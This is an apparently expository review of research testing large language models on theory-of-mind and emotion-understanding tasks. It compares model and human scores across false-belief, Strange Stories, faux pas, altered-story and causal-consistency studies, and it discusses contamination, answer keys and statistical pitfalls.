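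Kosinski suggests that models may have acquired theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, because tracking characters' beliefs helps a model predict the next word. As evidence, he notes that the models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, which would fit a single underlying ability. But most of the eleven models scored at or near zero on both kinds, so almost any general difference between strong and weak models would produce a high correlation. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, reply that researchers should also rule out explanations such as associative learning. They recommend building a case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as animal researchers do.

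### Five tests and 1,907 people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and models a wider set of tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, Strange Stories and faux pas. In the hinting test, a character makes an indirect request, such as remarking that it's hot in a room with a closed window. Strange Stories describe lies, jokes, misunderstandings and other situations in which a character doesn't mean exactly what they say. In a faux pas story, one character offends another without realising it.

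The researchers gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate chats, and to about 50 people. With the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part. This is how the models compared with people on the original versions of the tests:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | same, nearly perfect | same, nearly perfect | same, nearly perfect |
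| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hinting | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Strange Stories | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

The faux pas test differed from the others because the best model did badly and the worst model beat people. In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The scored question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the character did know.

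Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer anything about Lisa's knowledge, it might have considered both possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might have inferred that Lisa probably didn't know but held back from saying so. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time, which supports the third explanation. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training against unsupported claims made the model overcautious, but they had no access to that training and could not check.

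GPT-4's original answer is also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. Most adults assume that a friend wouldn't insult curtains she knew were new, and answers are scored on that assumption. GPT-3.5 lost a point for a similar reply in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), which used an Italian version of Strange Stories. In one story, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. The expected answer is that she is lying to persuade him. GPT-3.5 recognised that she was trying to persuade him but said it couldn't tell whether the threat was true.

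Even with the rephrased question about Lisa, a model that always answers "didn't know" gets a perfect score, because the speaker doesn't know in any of the faux pas stories. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories and gave them to the models and to 900 people. Each story had three versions. In one, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and the third was neutral. Both people's and GPT-4's answers changed with the version, but GPT-4 answered that it was unsure much more often. It did so in 42 of 90 answers to the neutral version, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

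LLaMA2 answered the neutral stories much as it answered those implying knowledge. It also answered, for every story, that somebody had said something they shouldn't have, even when the remark was harmless. Its success on the original test therefore seems to have come from a bias towards assuming ignorance and offence. Without the added versions, LLaMA2 would have appeared to understand social blunders better than people did.

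### Beliefs about beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested how far people and models can follow nested mental states. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as an affair, a death and rivalry at work, each with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten statements were about nested mental states, and ten were factual and of matching length.

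The paper counts the reader's own judgement as the first order. "Oliver thinks the slippers are in the box" is therefore second-order in this scheme, and "Ella thinks that Oliver thinks the slippers are in the box", which psychologists usually call a second-order belief, is third-order. The sixth order involves five mental states in the story itself. The percentages correct were:

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
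|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 |
| 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 |
| All | 90 | 89 | 84 |

The paper's abstract states that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order, but the difference, 52 correct answers against 46 out of 56, isn't statistically significant. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. The changes in scores between orders are also hard to interpret, because each order has only 14 different statements, which the researchers used under four conditions. Street and colleagues wonder whether people switch to a new mental process at the fifth order, where human scores rise. A simpler possibility is that a few of the fourth-order statements were unusually hard, though the researchers found nothing abnormal about them.

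The human scores are also based on majority answers, which can be more accurate than a typical person's. Street and colleagues collected 29,259 responses in the UK, one statement per person, but had only one answer per statement from each model. To make the two comparable, they counted people as right on a statement if the majority was right. If 70% of people judge each statement correctly, a typical person scores 70%, but the majority scores 100%. GPT-4 was therefore compared with the majority's answers, and the average individual may well have scored below 90%.

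People scored about seven points higher on the factual statements than on the mental-state questions, and GPT-4 scored about six points higher. Length and complicated grammar therefore don't explain all of their errors. Both gaps were small, whereas GPT-3 was almost perfect on ToMi's factual questions and close to guessing on its belief questions.

Training models to follow instructions seems to improve their scores a great deal. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with this extra training, scored 84% on questions about mental states, while PaLM scored 59%. The extra training can't have added much knowledge about people, so it may mainly have taught the model to use what it had already learned. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten and found a similar pattern. According to a later summary, the instruction-tuned models matched or beat the children,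 while the others did worse than the seven- and eight-year-olds.

### Strange Stories without the clues

In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) tested five models and 30 Hungarian university students on Strange Stories in English. One story is about a double bluff. An army captures an enemy soldier and asks him whether his side's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains. His captors expect him to lie, but he truthfully answers that the tanks are in the mountains. To get full marks, the reader has to explain that the soldier expects his captors to disbelieve him and search by the sea.

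The test also included stories that require an inference about something other than a mind. Some concern physical causes, such as why a burglar alarm went off. Others describe invented animals, so readers can't rely on general knowledge. In one, animals called "floots" climb so high that they grow drowsy from lack of oxygen, and scavengers eat them without hunting. The reader has to infer that the floots pass out and fall. On a scale from 0 to 2, people averaged 1.52 on the invented-animal stories and GPT-4o averaged 1.43. Both averaged at least 1.84 on every other kind of story, including those about mental states.

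Overall, GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly from the students', while GPT-3.5 and three small models (Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3) did clearly worse. Babarczy and colleagues also removed repeated clues and explicit statements from the stories, such as the statement that the prisoner will certainly lie. This lowered the three small models' scores much more than the students', while GPT-4o's scores did not fall significantly. The small models had evidently relied on those clues and statements.

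Other studies have also found that Strange Stories are now easy for strong models. In a study by Attanasio and colleagues, GPT-4 got all 13 stories right, while 54 young Italian adults averaged 11.5 and 51 autistic adults averaged 9.5. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama3-70b both got full marks, but the same two models graded the answers, which makes the result less convincing.

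### What exposure to language explains

Testing models can also provide evidence about people. Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from language, for example by hearing adults talk about what people think. If a system that learns only from text responds to a character's beliefs as strongly as people do, language could in principle be enough to teach this reasoning. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

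They used 192 short passages. In each, John puts a book in one place and somebody moves it to another, either in front of him or while he is away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the". For each model, the researchers calculated

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

where P is the probability the model assigns to each place as the next word. A model that keeps track of John should give a higher value when he was away than when he watched. For comparison, 613 people had each completed one passage.

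In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Whether John had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the models' log odds.

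The models matched people on a subtler effect. Both people and models were more likely to name the original place when the last sentence read "John thinks the book is in the" than when it read "John looks for the book in the", although John's belief was the same. People often use "thinks" when the thought is mistaken, and a learner could pick this up from text. The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models.

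Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language can explain the effect of "thinks" but not all of people's sensitivity to what John knows. This shortfall is striking because the models were trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. But the conclusion applies only to the models they tested, which did not include the strongest commercial systems. They had a good reason to leave those out, because companies do not disclose how they train them and a high score could come from something other than ordinary text. Larger models also tended to score higher, with no sign that 82.7% is a limit for models of this kind.

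### Scores of newer models

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task with 8,513 items in Chinese and English. The best models scored above 80% overall, while Llama 2 models from 2023 scored around 50%. On the tasks that earlier collections had used, average accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90 and 100%, so these tasks no longer separate strong models. Most models also did well on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal speech.

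The models did very badly on questions about what other people can see. Their median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a shared mistake, perhaps describing the scene from the wrong person's position. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a test about hidden emotions, which children master around the age of six. It scored only 62% on the See-Know Task, which is easier for children and tests whether they understand that someone needs to have looked at something to know what it is. Tong and colleagues argue that models learned the emotional material from text and lack the grounding in perception that children start with.

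The test's construction both strengthens and weakens this conclusion. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the stories, and the researchers revised or dropped items when its answers disagreed with those of the human annotators. This should have favoured GPT-5.1, which makes its score of 62% stronger evidence. But GPT-5.1 could not produce usable items for a task about how a scene looks from someone else's position, so the researchers made them by swapping different objects into five examples. A model that misreads one of these five puzzles therefore gets about a fifth of that task wrong. The researchers also asked for an option letter straight away, which is a poor way to test spatial problems that many people would want to sketch.

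Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed in 2007 that adults who know where an object really is overestimate how likely a character with a false belief is to look there. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* tested OpenAI models on the same kind of problem. GPT-5 did not show the bias. It put the probability that the character would look in the container where she believed the object was at about 100%, whatever it had learned about the true location. GPT-4o's answers varied widely but did not show the bias either.

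This result is more accurate than human performance but less like it. Strachan and colleagues had proposed that such differences arise because people have to suppress their own view of the world to answer from Sally's, while a system with no position of its own in the scene may have less to suppress. If so, models would not make the egocentric errors that simulation theorists cite, because models don't put themselves in Sally's place. But a model could also avoid these errors because it has learned that the right answer to this kind of puzzle is always the place where the character left the object.

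The newest Claude and Gemini scores come from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), in which the solver has to plan and act to make someone believe something. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 points above people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 and 21 points below people. A model that reads a story correctly may therefore not be able to act on what it implies, and models rank differently on different tasks. These were leading models in 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

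### Contamination

Test items have ended up in models' training text, a problem called contamination. Street and colleagues note that OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test questions, in GPT-4's training data. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it for test items. Trott and colleagues included models such as OLMo 2 partly because their training data is public.

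Researchers usually guard against memorized answers by writing new items. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of every published test, keeping the logic but changing the characters and events, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it had done so badly on the originals that memory can hardly have helped it. GPT-4's scores in 2023 therefore don't seem to have come from remembering particular items.

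Strachan and colleagues, Kosinski, and Street and colleagues all put their stories online, so later models may have been trained on them. A perfect score from a 2026 model on Kosinski's popcorn story would therefore be weaker evidence than GPT-4's was in 2023. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, address this with a program that generates new stories on demand and controls what each character sees. Most of the models they tested were still more accurate about events than about mental states, as GPT-3 had been, and bigger models weren't always better.

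Rewording a story leaves its plot familiar, and a model may have learned the plot's usual answer without any general grasp of belief. Kosinski replies that some exposure is unavoidable and is central to his argument, since children also seem to learn about minds from stories and conversation. He is right that learning from examples isn't cheating, but a test made only of familiar plots can't measure how far the learning carries over to stories with a different logic.

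### Answer keys and human baselines

In most of these tests, as in Social IQa, the correct answer is the one that people agree on. For CogToM, those people were trained graduate students and the research team. Such tests can't show that a model understands people better than the people who wrote the answer key do. When GPT-4 beats the human average on Strange Stories, it matches the scoring guide more consistently than individual volunteers do, which may be due to their lapses of attention as much as to its insight. A model can also lose points for a reasonable minority opinion, as GPT-4 did on the story about Lisa and the curtains.

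This reliance on agreement matters a great deal for hints, irony and feelings, but hardly at all for simple false beliefs, where the answer follows from the events.

The people who take the tests vary too. Strachan and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and their participants made almost no errors on false-belief stories. Trott and colleagues' participants were wrong about one time in six on stories with much the same plot. The difference may come from the wording, the format or the participants' attention, but it is larger than many of the gaps between people and models in this literature. Some online volunteers also let a chatbot answer for them, which mixes model answers into the human baseline if researchers do not detect it. Strachan and colleagues excluded 13 people who seemed to have done so or whose responses did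 not address the questions, and Street and colleagues removed machine-written responses from their data.

### One model counted as many

Statistical tests comparing groups of people assume that each participant is a separate individual. Strachan and colleagues treated 15 chats with GPT-4 as 15 observations, and Babarczy and colleagues counted five runs of each model as five "participants". But runs of the same model differ only because it picks its words partly at random. With the randomness switched off, 15 chats would be nearly identical, and researchers could run another 150 and get a much smaller p-value without learning anything more about the model.

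Repeated runs show how consistent a model is but, unlike a sample of 50 people, they can't support conclusions about a wider group, such as whether other models trained in the same way would do as well. Attanasio and colleagues avoided false precision by treating each model as a single case, but a single run of 13 stories gives little statistical power, and even GPT-4's perfect score was not significantly different from the average for people.

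Trott and colleagues' 41 models come closer to a proper sample, although many of them belong to the same five families. Testing more stories also helps, because it shows whether a result depends on a few particular plots. Neither more models nor more stories would show how a model reaches its answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues point out that the standard tests don't examine whether a language model has a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour, which is what "theory of mind" originally implied. A test-taker with such a causal model should give consistent answers to different questions about the same person, but most story tests ask only one or two.

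## Reworded and logically equivalent tests

A person or model can pass ordinary Sally-Anne stories by always naming the place where the object was first. A story that keeps the familiar wording but changes what Sally can know reveals this shortcut, because a person or model using it will still name the first place.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues that one failure on an altered task can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly, such as 5 × 5, and then fails on 213 × 261, it scores 99%, but it has probably memorised the small products rather than learned to multiply.

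### A see-through bag of popcorn

Ullman began with the story that Kosinski had given to models, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she no longer has a false belief, despite the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

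He wrote three more versions of this story and four of another, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box:

| Change to the story | Right answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | anything but a confident "chocolate" | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it's popcorn | popcorn | 97% |
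| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

GPT-3.5 was less certain when the question was less direct. In the transparent-bag story, Ullman also had it complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, and it favoured "popcorn" at 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" here too, and Ullman traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space in the text. The extra space is irrelevant to the story, so an answer that depends on it is weak evidence for or against the model's understanding of Sam.

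In seven of the eight altered stories, the right answer is where the cat is or what the bag contains. Someone who always reports the facts, ignoring what Sam or John believes, would get all seven right. The altered stories therefore have the same weakness as true-belief controls, and are informative only about a solver that also passes the originals.

### Better models, worse answers

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's alterations into a larger test of 183 questions based on 40 stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, GPT-4 was never right. An older GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and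 71% on those two alterations, respectively.

GPT-4 scored zero because it applied the familiar plot every time, whereas guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. The older model's higher scores probably don't mean that it understood people better. The GPT-3 model that Sap and colleagues tested on ToMi often named an object's latest location whether or not the character had seen the move, and always doing so would earn full marks on Ullman's alterations. GPT-4 did take account of some changes, scoring 83% when somebody told the character about the move.

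Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model's training text contains few stories in which somebody comes home and sees the cat in plain view. Companies also tune chat models to be cooperative, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, including a label that Sam can't read. Even if both reasons are right, the failures would still matter in a model that has to deal with real people, who encounter such ordinary situations.

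### People on the altered stories

Ullman called his alterations trivial but did not try them on people. Strachan and colleagues tested them on 757 people and confirmed that GPT models did badly, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

This undermines Shapira and colleagues' rule that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, since by that rule many adults don't have it either. It also casts doubt on the items. Strachan and colleagues point out that the alterations change physical facts as well as beliefs, so a wrong answer might come from sticking to a familiar script or from not considering what "transparent" implies. The cat story also still includes the sentence that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a hurried reader could easily take as a cue for the usual answer. The question is then where John will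 look for the cat, but somebody who can see a cat through glass has no need to look for it.

Human errors don't fully excuse the models, because GPT-4 got every item wrong on two alterations. The useful figure for each alteration is the difference between the model's score and people's. Without a human baseline, an altered test can show that a model is inconsistent, but not that it is less consistent than people are.

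### Reasoning models and the altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the exercise with reasoning models. Ullman's stories were online by then and might have been in the models' training text, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles, with two items for each. They gave half marks to an answer that came close or that the model later corrected. These are the percentages of the available marks:

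| Alteration | GPT-5 | Claude, reasoning | Claude, not reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, misleading label | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Label the character can't use | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| The character wrote the label | 75 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Moved object, transparent containers | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
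| Moved object, "on" instead of "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The character hears about the move | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude with the labelled containers. But nearly every model tested here also failed on the two alterations that GPT-4 had failed on in 2023. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

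De Haan and colleagues think these items are hard because the solver has to picture the scene. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same models did well on a story about a transparent container with a misleading label. Ullman's version of that story states that you can see what is inside, whereas his cat story leaves the reader to work out that John will see the cat. The models may have needed that explicit statement, or the moved-object plot may be so familiar that it is harder to override. With only two items per alteration and no human participants, the study can't show which explanation is right. It tested models from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since.

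### Right about false beliefs, wrong about true ones

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a paraphrased version of ToMi. These include true-belief controls:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
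| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

"Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons. As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score on false beliefs rose from mediocre to nearly perfect, but its score on true beliefs fell by as much, so its average did not change. More reasoning seems to have made it more likely to assume that a character is mistaken, but no better at telling which characters are. Not every model followed this pattern, since o1's score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% between low and high effort. A paper that reported only the false-belief column would have given o1-preview a perfect score.

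### Searching for stories a model gets wrong

Writing altered stories by hand is slow, and researchers may miss important ones. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the work with a program called ExploreToM, which builds stories from a small set of actions. A character can enter or leave a room, put an object in a container, carry it to another room, change it (such as by salting an apple), chat about a topic, or pass on news privately or publicly. A character can also watch in secret, or miss an event because of a distraction that nobody else notices.

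For each action, the researchers programmed who learns what. If Beth salts the apple in front of Charles while Anne is out, the program records that Charles knows about the salt, that Anne doesn't, and that Beth knows that Charles knows. The program then produces questions and answers from these records, so no language model writes the answer key. The researchers had people answer 100 of the questions, and 99% of their answers matched the key.

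The program then looks for stories that a particular model finds hard. It extends stories three actions at a time, and prefers to extend the unfinished story with the lowest value of

f(story) = g(story) + h(story)

Here g is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h is a penalty of at most 0.1 that shrinks as more of the possible continuations meet the researchers' requirements, such as having three characters. The program therefore prioritizes stories that the model already gets wrong and that can still be finished in the required form. This method is called A* search.

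Sclar and colleagues ran the search with 18 different sets of actions. GPT-4o did worst on the set where objects moved between containers and between rooms, getting 9% of the first-order questions right. Llama-3.1-70B did worst on the set that combined moving objects with secret watchers and distracted characters, getting none right. On their easiest sets, GPT-4o scored 77% and Llama 75%. On 1,000 questions drawn at random from all the stories selected to be hard for them, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

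All of these figures are low by design. If a solver gets 90% of questions right, makes its mistakes at random, and is given 50 stories with four questions each, its score on its worst story will be 50% or less about 93% of the time. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-4o would misunderstand an ordinary story. Testing a model on stories that the program selected against a different model is fairer. GPT-4o got 68% of the questions right on Llama's hard stories, seven points better than on its own, so some of the difficulty was specific to each model but much of it was shared.

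Many of the mistakes also had little to do with understanding minds. For some questions, every character would give the same answer, so the model only has to follow events. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answer depends on the character. A model that has lost track of where an object is will also be wrong about who knows where it is.

Ullman decided not to publish a program that generates altered stories because he feared that a model could learn from its output and pass the test, and researchers would still not know what it had learned. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 of their generated examples, and its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. It improved by only six points on BigToM, another test of beliefs, and not at all on FANToM, which uses long conversations. The researchers attribute this to the length of the conversations.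 Ullman's worry still seems justified, because it is no longer possible to tell from the ToMi score whether the model has learned about beliefs or about stories of this type.

### Knowing what Mary knows, and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models, and three questions about each. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the chips inside are mouldy. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The stories leave the reader to infer that the character is unaware, because stating it with a word such as "notice" or "believe" could reveal to a model what is being tested. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%.

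| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

All five models could identify that Mary didn't know, but they often predicted her behaviour as if she did. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. After reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control, as if the neighbour knew about the snake.

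This is the curse of knowledge, which affects people too. GPT-5 showed no sign of it on Birch and Bloom's problem, probably because that problem looks like a false-belief test and the supermarket scenario doesn't.

The models could use the fact that Mary was unaware, but often did so only after a question had brought it up. When Gu and colleagues included a model's own answer about Mary's awareness in the next question, GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour rose from 50% to 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67% to 97%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely changed the scores.

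I put less weight on the third column of the table. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Did Mary act sensibly, given what she knew?" or "Was it a good idea to buy those chips?", and a solver who takes it the second way will answer no. The reminder raised Claude's score on this question to 84%, which suggests that ambiguity isn't the only problem, but GPT-4o's rose only to 42%. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do. People also had an advantage, because the researchers kept only stories that all three human annotators had judged valid.

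### Fruit, films and a causal model of minds

Unlike tests that alter a story so that the right answer changes, Muchovej and colleagues kept the logic of a problem while changing everything on its surface. They treat a theory of mind as a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Someone who has one should apply it systematically when circumstances vary (coherence), apply it in different settings (abstractness), and use the same model to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions (consistency). The theory can meet these criteria without resembling a human one. The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

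In their first problem, ContainerWorld, a character such as Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes both fruits or only one of them. The task is to predict which container he will open.

Jason can have nine combinations of beliefs and three of likes, which makes 27 cases. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he dislikes one fruit, believes the box contains only that fruit, and believes the basket contains some of the fruit he likes. This is true in four of the 27 cases, so a sensible predictor answers "box" about 85% of the time. The researchers also varied what the containers really held, which shouldn't affect the answer, for a total of 243 versions of the problem.

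They compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several rule-based programs. One weighed beliefs, desires and the cost of walking, as a person would. Each of the others left out some of these factors, and the simplest considered only cost, so it always chose the box. GPT-4o agreed best with the complete program, so it passed the coherence test without simply answering "box" every time.

The second problem, MovieWorld, takes place at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the character can't see both. Action, romance and action-romance films replace apples, oranges and both, and a longer wait replaces a longer walk. Every version of the fruit problem has a counterpart in MovieWorld, so a solver with one general theory should give matching answers.

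GPT-4o still agreed best with the complete program, but less closely than before, and the runner-up was a program that ignored beliefs. Its answers to the two problems also matched poorly. The researchers correlated its predictions about fruit with its predictions about films, then did the same for its inferences about what a character must have believed or wanted, given what the character did:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two problems |
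|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 |
| The desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

A perfect match would be 1. Only the inferences about beliefs came reasonably close.

The two problems may not be quite equivalent, however. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just the apple from a box that holds both, but someone who likes action and dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance. If such a person expects the earlier film to be a mixture and the later one to be pure action, waiting is sensible, yet the rule-based programs predict the earlier film. This affects two of the 27 combinations, which matters when only four others call for waiting. It may also have confused the inferences about desires, where the match was worst. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with programs, so their study doesn't show how well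 two sets of human answers would have matched.

The test of consistency doesn't have this problem, because it stays within one setting. If GPT-4o predicts that Jason will walk to the basket only when he thinks the box is full of oranges, then when told that he walked there, it should infer that he thought so. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate which mental states GPT-4o's own predictions implied, and compared these with the ones it inferred. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and tested whether it then predicted that action. GPT-4o scored well below perfect on both measures, for fruit and for films.

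Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. Its imperfect score doesn't quite show that, but a solver working from a single causal model should have done much better. The researchers expect other models to perform similarly but haven't tested any. An earlier version of the paper, included in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), had a title about large language models in general. The later title refers only to GPT-4o, which is the right scope. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the method would be well worth repeating on current ones.

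### What would count as having a theory of mind

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests psychologists use on children, then either the models have theory of mind or the tests never measured it. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that we judge minds by more than their answers, and that "have a nice day" from a recording doesn't mean what it means from a person. Children also pass after hearing far less language than a model takes in, and we have reason to think that children and models are built differently. Passing a test can therefore be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a model. Ullman recommends starting from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind.

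Unlike Ullman, De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as the same thing, for their purposes, as having it. Ullman attributes the failures to a model that never learned the principle, while they think the model has most of the necessary skill but is easily thrown off by odd wording. The results on Mary and the chips favour their interpretation for that kind of failure, since a reminder that added no new information restored the right prediction. GPT-4o's inconsistency about Jason favours Ullman's, since nothing in the wording was misleading.

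Researchers also disagree about whether a model should share human weaknesses. In their note to a second workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the editors observe that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence of how the mind works, while engineers treat it as an error to correct. GPT-5 did not show the curse of knowledge on Birch and Bloom's problem, which an engineer would count as a success and a psychologist would take as a sign that the model uses a different process from people.

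Muchovej and colleagues' standard avoids that disagreement because it requires only that a solver's answers be consistent with one another. It is demanding, though, and nobody has shown that ordinary people would meet it on these problems. It also leaves open whether the theory has to be specifically about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that a model handled false beliefs partly with mechanisms it also used for out-of-date photographs. Such a model might reason quite reliably about Sally's beliefs and still, by some definitions, have no theory of mind.

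## Tests of recognising and predicting emotions

The events in a story don't determine what a character feels, so writers of emotion tests have to take the correct answers from a theory of emotion, experts, the majority opinion of onlookers, or the person who had the feeling. Language models now score higher than the average person on most tests that rely on theories, experts or onlookers. When the correct answer is the person's own report, models still tend to do at least as well as human strangers, but both are often wrong.

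### What Alfonso feels

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times.

In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves the workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers come from appraisal theory, in which relief follows when something unwelcome ends, so only "relief" scores a point. A real person in Alfonso's position might mostly feel hope if he wanted the supervisor's job, so the item tests whether someone knows what the theory predicts for a typical person.

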